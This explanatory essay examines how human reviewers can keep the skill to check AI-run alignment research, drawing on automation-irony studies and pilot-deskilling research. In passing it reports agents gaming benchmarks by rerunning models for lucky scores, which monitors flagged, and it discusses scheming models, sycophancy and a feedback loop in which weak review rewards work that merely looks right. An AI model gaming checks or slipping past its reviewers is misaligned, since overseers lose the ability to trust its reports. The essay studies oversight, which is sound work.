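# Keeping human alignment expertise when AI does the research

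## What people are still meant to do when AI does alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems safe and faithful to the intentions of the people who build and use them. Most of it concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. These models also pick up unwanted habits. Some flatter their users, and some will state a falsehood under pressure even though they otherwise give the right answer. Alignment researchers look for such habits, try to explain them and change the training to remove them. They also have to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, which is harder.

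AI companies now want AI systems to do most of this work, an arrangement known as automated alignment research. People would still check, correct and approve the work. So far, the people who can do this have learned how by doing research.

### One project, from question to result

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief, even when it is false. For example, a model might agree with a user who says the Great Wall of China is surely visible from the Moon, yet answer correctly when asked without that hint. Researchers could test whether further training can remove this tendency without making the model worse at other things.

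In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described how such a project runs. It starts with a measure. Public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) exist for sycophancy, and before admitting one the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. The untrained model's score on each benchmark is the baseline. Then comes an idea for a fix. Nearly all the methods in this case trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had generated itself. After the training the model sits the tests again, and the result is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

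closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

On each benchmark, zero means no change and one means a perfect score. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that leaves even one of them unimproved scores zero overall. The team also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, to catch fixes that damage the model. They kept a last benchmark out of the search for a method and used it to check whether the fix holds on unfamiliar questions. In the study's comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

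That number comes from an experiment with a tiny model and short tests. No benchmark settles whether the same fix would keep a far larger model honest through a week of real work, so that is a matter of judgement.

People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for this project. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, did the reading, proposed the methods, wrote the code and ran the training.

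### The plan to hand the work over

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out the general form of the plan before criticising it. Under the plan, developers first build agents that can do empirical work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and each generation takes over more of the research. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they receive the main responsibility for the research.

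Each step produces what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the model, which then helps assess its successor. An error in one assessment can therefore pass into all the later ones.

The human job changes considerably over the course of the plan. Early on, people set the targets and put the safety assessment together. They judge whether results hold outside the experiment, and whether a model behaves better or has only learned to score better. Later, the agents invent the metrics and lines of research, and increasingly write the assessment too. People evaluate the results, set the broad direction and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare them at this stage to a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. The comparison is apt,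 but it should worry the planners, because funding bodies rely on working scientists to review research, and few people would still be working scientists in the late stage of this plan.

In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for automating the research anyway because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable while safety work waits for people, the people run out of time. He aims for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of the research. Short of hand-off, people might let an automated process run, read the work as it appears and step in only when they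 see a problem, though how well this works depends on how well they can spot problems.

### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI itself and how its developers trained it. Most real evaluation combines the two.

To judge an output, a person reads the paper, follows the argument and perhaps reruns the experiment. This takes skill, because the reader has to know what a sound comparison looks like and notice when one is missing. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help, for instance by having AI systems criticise each other's work in front of a human judge. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far these methods can go, and doubts that they would let average online crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory. AI systems can already do some of the checking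 by reproducing published results, although a flawed experiment can also reproduce perfectly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they could reproduce papers' results from the original code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

Judging the process is more like trusting a surgeon based on their training and record. Researchers observe how an AI behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, look inside the model where their methods allow it, and infer how it will behave on tasks they cannot check. This still requires people who can design revealing tests and correctly grade the answers on which the inference is based. If people get worse at grading outputs, their evidence about the process also gets worse.

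How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith is most comfortable with work that a clear metric can measure, and fairly hopeful about experimental work that resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, where people have to think a question through because neither experiment nor proof can settle it.

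### How far the handover has gone

The study by Chen and colleagues had a clear metric. It covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen.

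For comparison, the team recruited 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average), each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

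This result probably overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers could not revise their ideas in the light of results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone pushes it up. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, which is roughly what one would expect of untested first drafts. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading companies might have done better. From the result, they propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

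The study also found that thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems of this kind, experienced people's ideas gave no measurable benefit. The study tested people only as sources of ideas, so it is unknown whether they would have helped as reviewers. Software did most of the reviewing. One AI monitor read each method's code before training, and another searched the records afterwards and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because agents had rerun the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. Since no person could rerun so many experiments, each agent also had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any result, and a human checker would probably start from those papers.

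In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rated research and development across the company on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large portions of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

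These ratings are uncertain. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI work is risky and that there is no standard method. The index also covers AI research as a whole and gives no separate share for alignment. In one July week, safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. If both figures count computing in the same way, this suggests that safety work relied on AI more heavily than other research did.

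Judging by Anthropic's monitoring figures, people review little of this activity. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week went to people, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. Human attention is also scarce in ordinary engineering, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on the company's output.

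In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on its 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). People remained in control, and most of the speed-up came from their use of AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

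### Work that has no clear test

Bowkis and colleagues argue that success on benchmarks is a poor guide to the rest of alignment research. They call a task crisp if experts can verify success and agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

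Two such tasks are especially important in a safety assessment. One is deciding what an experiment reveals about the real danger, since nobody can test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. The other is combining evidence from different studies. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it may be close to one in five. Treating such studies as independent can make the conclusion badly overconfident, even if each study is otherwise sound.

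People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI systems to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name the file for a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. The name is easy to change, but a reviewer whose experience is with human mistakes may never think to check it. Agents that share the same training will tend to make the same mistakes, and they produce far more work to review. Other sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again, but in alignment the correction could come after a dangerous model has been released.

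This is an argument supported by scattered examples. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They leave the obvious experiment to future work, in which one team would hide errors in a body of research and another would look for them. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he expects agents that are good at experiments to do much of the work of testing and improving the checking methods. The two sides disagree mainly about how much will still depend on judgement once those methods have improved. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that choosing and training better human judges will be enough, which limits what to expect from preserving human skill. But the oversight methods they discuss still leave some judgement calls to people, so the skill of those people matters.

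Evaluative skill is the ability to tell sound research from flawed research and to say what is wrong with it. People can end up without it in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. It threatens today's experienced researchers, and some of Anthropic's staff raised this concern in a company survey. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which a person would have learned it. It threatens future researchers. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified both dangers in automated factories.

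It is unclear who will be able to check this work in two years, or in five. The 28 researchers in the August study had an average of two and a half years in the field. Someone who starts at the end of 2026 won't have that much experience until the middle of 2029. OpenAI hopes to have built an AI researcher by March 2028, more than a year earlier.

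## Why watching automated work weakens the people who watch it

The worry about reviewers who no longer do research resembles an older one about operators of automated industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by for trouble. The paper reports no new experiment. Its argument has several steps, supported by studies of plant operators and pilots, and some of the steps apply to research much better than others.

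### What automation leaves for people to do

A designer who thinks operators are inefficient and unreliable will automate everything possible and leave them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The designer didn't choose these tasks to suit people's strengths, and may have given little thought to how to help people do them. In practice, the operators have to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call a more experienced colleague.

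Operators who take over from an automated system need manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. According to Bainbridge, experts who have only been watching may have become beginners again. They may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment a moment earlier. And because people take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than ordinary running requires.

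Finding the fault requires knowing how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people build this knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. She compares unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Classroom teaching is not enough without practice, because people understand little of it and remember less. Operators also need a mental picture of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to form. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

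People are bad at monitoring a system when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites laboratory work in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

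A more basic problem is that operators are asked to check a machine that does the job better than they do, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. Operators can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's when they disagree.

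These effects can stay hidden for years. The first people to monitor an automated plant had previously run it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Good supervision in the early years is therefore poor evidence that supervision will stay good. Alignment research is still at this early stage, because most of the people now able to review agents' work learned the field before agents could do much of it.

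### Bainbridge's remedies and her doubts about them

Bainbridge found problems with most of the obvious remedies. Operators who have to notice rare faults quickly need alarms, perhaps alarms on the alarms, but a wall of flashing red lights confuses people. A screen can show the correct value next to the actual one, but operators will not watch it if the two almost always match. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond saving, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

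She rejected the idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Anyone who plans to test reviewers with planted errors has to answer that objection.

Her advice on the take-over itself depends on how quickly a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can be left for several minutes, operators have time to work out what is happening and act. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

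Her remedy for fading skill was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, and told them to provide simulator practice instead. At least some operators would have run the process by hand willingly. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and practice in recognising known faults does not teach people to deal with new ones. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies and giving people practice in solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover every case, and she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Operators get less practice on the job as automation improves, so the most successful systems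 may need the greatest investment in training. It is awkward to ask a budget committee for that money, because these systems have the fewest visible failures.

### What the experiments found

People who watch a process are worse at noticing and correcting faults than people who run it, which psychologists later called the out-of-the-loop problem. It comes partly from lost skill and partly from not knowing what the system is currently doing, which can happen to an expert within a single session.

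*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a general pattern in which more automation improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails. The paper likens this to trees, which fall harder the higher they are. The main evidence is the group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of a given step or handles later steps. The steps, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

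For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down (nine experiments) and −0.29 for people's awareness of the situation (eleven experiments). The individual results varied a lot, and several experiments found no decline.

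The harm was greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of them seem to have measured it. If the pattern holds for research, an agent that searches the literature and plots results threatens its supervisors' understanding less than one that decides which experiment to run next. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues were already choosing actions.

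Most of the participants were students in laboratories, and experienced professionals may react differently. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) studied licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full simulator. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they showed no sign of handling failures worse.

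Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed, but the automated system that guided the crews kept working. To measure awareness, crews were asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop. The first objection is the important one for research review, where the fault is likely to be in the agent's own work. Still, Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider it an open question whether its findings apply there.

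None of this shows directly that people learn to check work by doing it, but an experiment from the 1970s comes closer. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens had 18 students either steer a cursor after a moving target or watch a simulated autopilot steer it. The cursor's response to the controls changed from time to time, and the students pulled a trigger when they noticed. One group steered for three days and then watched for three. A second group did the reverse, and a third watched throughout.

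People who were steering noticed the changes faster and more accurately than people who were watching. Students who had steered first were also better watchers afterwards than students who were new to the task. For students who only watched, three days of watching did not improve their performance over the next three. Students who watched first had a small advantage when they began steering, but it had disappeared by the second day of testing. Watchers can't feel the controls, so the benefit of having steered must have come from something the students had learned about the system. This is good evidence for Bainbridge's claim about knowledge, but it comes from a simple task and a few days' practice.

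However, *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviewed the research on fault detection and found it sparse and contradictory. In one study, people found 70% of engine faults when they did the monitoring task manually and under 40% when they supervised an automated version. But in complex tasks such as landing an aircraft, pilots sometimes noticed faults better with the automation on. Gawron favours the explanation that doing a task helps people find faults if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. So a reviewer in a research lab who is overloaded with routine coding may check work less well than one who has handed some of that coding to AI.

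The review also covers a study of fault diagnosis, which is closer to research than steering is. Thirty maritime students used either a system that required them to enter the relevant values or one that did the whole diagnosis. Both systems gave the same advice, yet the students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. When the students later worked without either system, those who had entered values themselves approached problems in a more structured way.

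Automation bias is a different problem that can also affect people who still have their skills. It is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss it alongside anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They report that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. An alignment researcher who reviews ten kinds of project will often be in that position.

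### When reviewers' approval becomes training data

Unlike a plant's control system, an AI system may change as its operators get worse at their job, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how users respond to them. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could turn Bainbridge's problem into a feedback loop. For example, a tired reviewer might approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If training treats the approval as a success, the next model will produce more work of that kind, with confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and reviewers will have even less reason to think. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers train on approval and approval is a poor guide to whether the work is right.

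Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they have not tested it. The evidence they cite concerns single links.

| Link | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI weakens the skills that checking needs | Studies report lost skill and less critical thinking among people who use AI | Some evidence, none of it from alignment research |
| Weaker or tired reviewers approve more bad work | Programmers take an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests | Evidence of shallow checking; the effect of declining skill on approvals is an inference |
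| Training on approval favours work that is easy to approve | Users prefer and trust models that flatter them | Evidence from chat; conjecture for research agents |
| Easily approved work weakens reviewers further | Smooth interaction gives people fewer occasions for independent judgement | Conjecture |

The third link is dangerous even if reviewers never get worse, because such training does not correct the mistakes that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. The loop may also lead reviewers to notice fewer mistakes each time it repeats.

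The loop in which tired people's approvals shape the next model also depends on where the training signal comes from. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked towards benchmark scores, which a tired reviewer could not have distorted by approving too much. The loop is more likely to operate on work that has no clear test, where a person's opinion is the only score. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI systems, and take this as a further reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models. That change would also break the loop, but it would remove the human correction as well.

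### How a research reviewer differs from a plant operator

Bainbridge's operators might have seconds to act, but a person reviewing an experiment usually has hours or days, and can look things up, ask a colleague and run the experiment again. Bainbridge ends by saying that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Fast manual skill hardly matters in this work. Reviewers who have lost track of a project can also recover by reading its records, if their employer gives them the time. Stopping a single experiment does little harm, and in such cases Bainbridge would simply shut the process down. Stopping a whole research programme is harder, because companies want to automate it to avoid waiting for people.

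The half-hour limit on attention does not transfer neatly either. It comes from studies of people watching displays on which almost nothing happens, while people who supervise agents have too much to look at. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, its plans, its use of tools and its exchanges with other programs, all produced faster than anyone can properly review them. This overload also makes faults hard to find, but the old studies of attention do not show how large that effect is.

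In other ways the reviewer is worse off than a plant operator. A plant has known targets, so an alarm can go off when a pressure leaves its range, but a badly designed experiment can return a clean, plausible number every time. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to think of another experiment whose result would be different if the claimed explanation were wrong. Plant operators may also watch the same equipment for years, while agents may invent new methods every few months, so a reviewer who remembers all the old methods can still be out of date.

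More time does not make up for missing knowledge. Someone who has never seen a training run go wrong for a silly reason will probably not think of that reason even on the tenth reading. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and her point applies almost unchanged to research. A summary that an agent has polished for a busy reviewer may even make matters worse. Bainbridge cites memory research suggesting that people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning, and she wonders whether operators would learn much from a display so clear that they did not have to think.

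Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) return to Bainbridge in *The ironies of 'human factors'* and agree that people who monitor automation cannot be unskilled, because they would not know what they were looking at or looking for. They also defend human variability, which engineers tend to treat as a source of error. In their view, people's ability to depart from the plan keeps systems running in situations the designers did not imagine. This is a reason not to replace expert review with a checklist, which covers only the errors its author thought of.

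Hollnagel and Dekker question an assumption that Bainbridge did not discuss explicitly. This assumption, the substitution principle, holds that new technology can take over part of the work and have only the effects its designers intended. They argue that it fails when the parts of a system affect one another. Their essay offers no measurements, but the argument fits a research lab well. A junior researcher who spends a month on an experiment produces a result and also learns how such experiments go wrong. If an agent does the same experiment, the lab may get an equally good result in a day, but the junior researcher misses that month of practice.

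## What aviation shows about skills left to automation

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers can test them in simulators that closely reproduce their own aircraft. They are licensed professionals, unlike the students in most of the laboratory experiments. On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer follows the route. A flight director shows pilots where to steer when they fly by hand. Flying on "raw data" means switching off the autopilot and the flight director and working from the basic instruments.

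### Hand control and recent practice

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline; 69 flew the Airbus A320 on short routes and 57 flew the larger A340 on long ones. The short-haul pilots had each made about 16 landings in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots about three. In a simulator, each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich on raw data, in gusty wind and low cloud. The researchers measured how far each aircraft strayed from the radio beams that mark the correct path to the runway.

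The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, although at each rank they had more flying hours than their short-haul colleagues. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and found that the long-haul pilots' typical error was about twice that of the short-haul pilots between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach. The long-haul pilots were also more likely to settle slightly off the correct path, while the short-haul pilots kept correcting. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest that flying by hand takes more effort for pilots who are out of practice, so these pilots tolerate small errors to save effort.

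The two groups flew different aircraft, which may account for part of the gap. Airbus designed the two types to handle alike, but the A340 is less agile and approaches the runway faster. The study is also better evidence about practice than about automation, because long-haul pilots make few landings however much they use the autopilot.

Ebbatson's doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009; journal article 2010), avoided the first problem by testing 66 pilots who all flew the Boeing 737 for the same airline. Each pilot flew a simulated approach by hand with one engine shut down and a crosswind, then had to break off the landing because the runway was hidden in cloud. An examiner graded the flying and the simulator recorded it.

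The examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak. Performance depended significantly on how much hand-flying they had done recently, but not over their careers. Airspeed control was among the skills that suffered, and poor airspeed control contributes to many accidents. The pilots reported flying an average of three long manual approaches in the previous month, ranging from none to ten.

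All of these pilots had passed their annual licence check immediately before the exercise. They had therefore already warmed up for several hours in the simulator, and any weakness the exercise revealed had not stopped them from passing the check. The study can't show what caused the weakness, because pilots have some choice about when to fly by hand, and those who do it well may do it more often. When asked, 77% of the pilots said that flying automated aircraft had made their skills worse.

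### Navigation and diagnosis

Flying without automation also requires pilots to know where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether to believe the instruments. Ebbatson's exercise was too short to test most of this. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested it directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots spent about five hours in the study, mostly in a simulator. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

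The pilots' hand control was mostly sound. During the arrival on raw data, they went off course once in 48 assignments, missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots seven times and the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times. They made fewer such errors with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with everything switched off.

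This result doesn't necessarily contradict the one for long-haul pilots, because the two studies used different measures. Haslbeck and colleagues measured small deviations from the ideal path, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as a needle at the end of its scale. Pilots can lose a lot of precision before they make errors of that size.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the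 wrong heading afterwards. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

According to Casner and colleagues, the serious errors came when pilots failed to consult the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide on the next step. The computer normally does most of this. Casner told the news service Inside Science that keeping this picture of the flight in mind is "flat-out intellectual work".

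In the last part of the study, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from the assigned value, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
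| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but they differed in what they did next. All five who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument gave a correct speed. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed it, but eight set off the stall warning at least four times, and one of them set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures, which would support Bainbridge's doubts about drilling people on known faults.

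The study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier. Trattner (2026) explains the problem in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for evaluating AI tools that help people check claims. If people do worse when a tool is removed, the drop shows how much the tool was contributing at that moment, but not how using it has affected them. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign people to different kinds of practice and test them later without the tool. The navigation exercise mainly tests how much the pilots' tools were contributing at the time.

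The case for real loss therefore rests partly on the pilots' own reports of thorough early training and partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. Mengelkoch's team trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand control had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and similar cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues found the same pattern, but the 1971 experiment, unlike theirs, measured people before and after the break.

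The two kinds of skill are still harder to compare than they seem. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, so they had some practice in hand control but none in beacon navigation. Speed errors and wrong headings also have no common scale.

### Pilots who kept following the flight

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76).

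Casner and colleagues think this reflects habit. Some pilots use the time that automation frees to follow the flight closely, which keeps their skills in use, and others let their minds wander. The idea is plausible and matters a lot for anyone who supervises AI agents, but the evidence is thin. The study had 16 participants, so the measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The researchers measured mind-wandering on the day of the test, not over the preceding years, so the result may only mean that inattentive people make more mistakes. They also question whether people can learn to monitor better when the system seldom fails.

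### Air France 447

The airspeed fault in the simulator resembles the one that led to the crash of Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

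The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot kept raising it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

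The crew had to recognise that the speed readings were unreliable, which called for a known procedure, and later that the aircraft was stalling. Within eleven seconds the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds, but the crew did not connect this with the procedure. The BEA concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall. As in the simulator study, pointing out a fault did not lead to the right response.

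The pilots had flown plenty of hours but had little recent practice at the controls. In the previous 30 days, the co-pilot who was flying had flown 61 hours and made one landing. The other co-pilot had made two landings and the captain three, which is about normal for the long-haul pilots in the study of 126. But more landings might not have helped much, since landing gives little practice in flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

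Part of the problem may have been that the co-pilots had never learned some of the skills they needed (never-skilling), rather than that they had lost them (deskilling). Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but the courses on which they first qualified to fly an Airbus did not include that exercise. The only stall training that the report lists for the second co-pilot was a session on flying with degraded controls, from a course he had finished in 1998.

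The aircraft also made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, just as the recorded speeds became invalid, while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot eventually, and correctly, lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem. The two co-pilots also took control from each other without announcing it. BEA's 41 safety recommendations cover training, but also cockpit design, certification, simulators and the arrangements for relieving the captain. One accident with this many causes can't show how much lost skill contributed, or how often other crews with the same training would have coped.

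### What carries over to research

Almost everything research reviewers do is cognitive, so the encouraging results on hand control offer them little reassurance. They have to remember which claims depend on which experiments, notice when a result looks odd and find an independent way to check it. If the pattern holds in research, a scientist who has spent a year supervising agents may still be able to run an evaluation, much as the pilots could still tune a beacon, but lose track of what the results have and haven't established. Colleagues might notice only that the scientist can still run evaluations.

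The instrument faults also suggest that a good reviewer who becomes suspicious of a measurement has to check it against one that does not share its assumptions, much as a pilot with a faulty altimeter had to look at another one. When the airspeed probes failed, every speed reading was wrong at once. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger in a set of safety studies with a common flaw.

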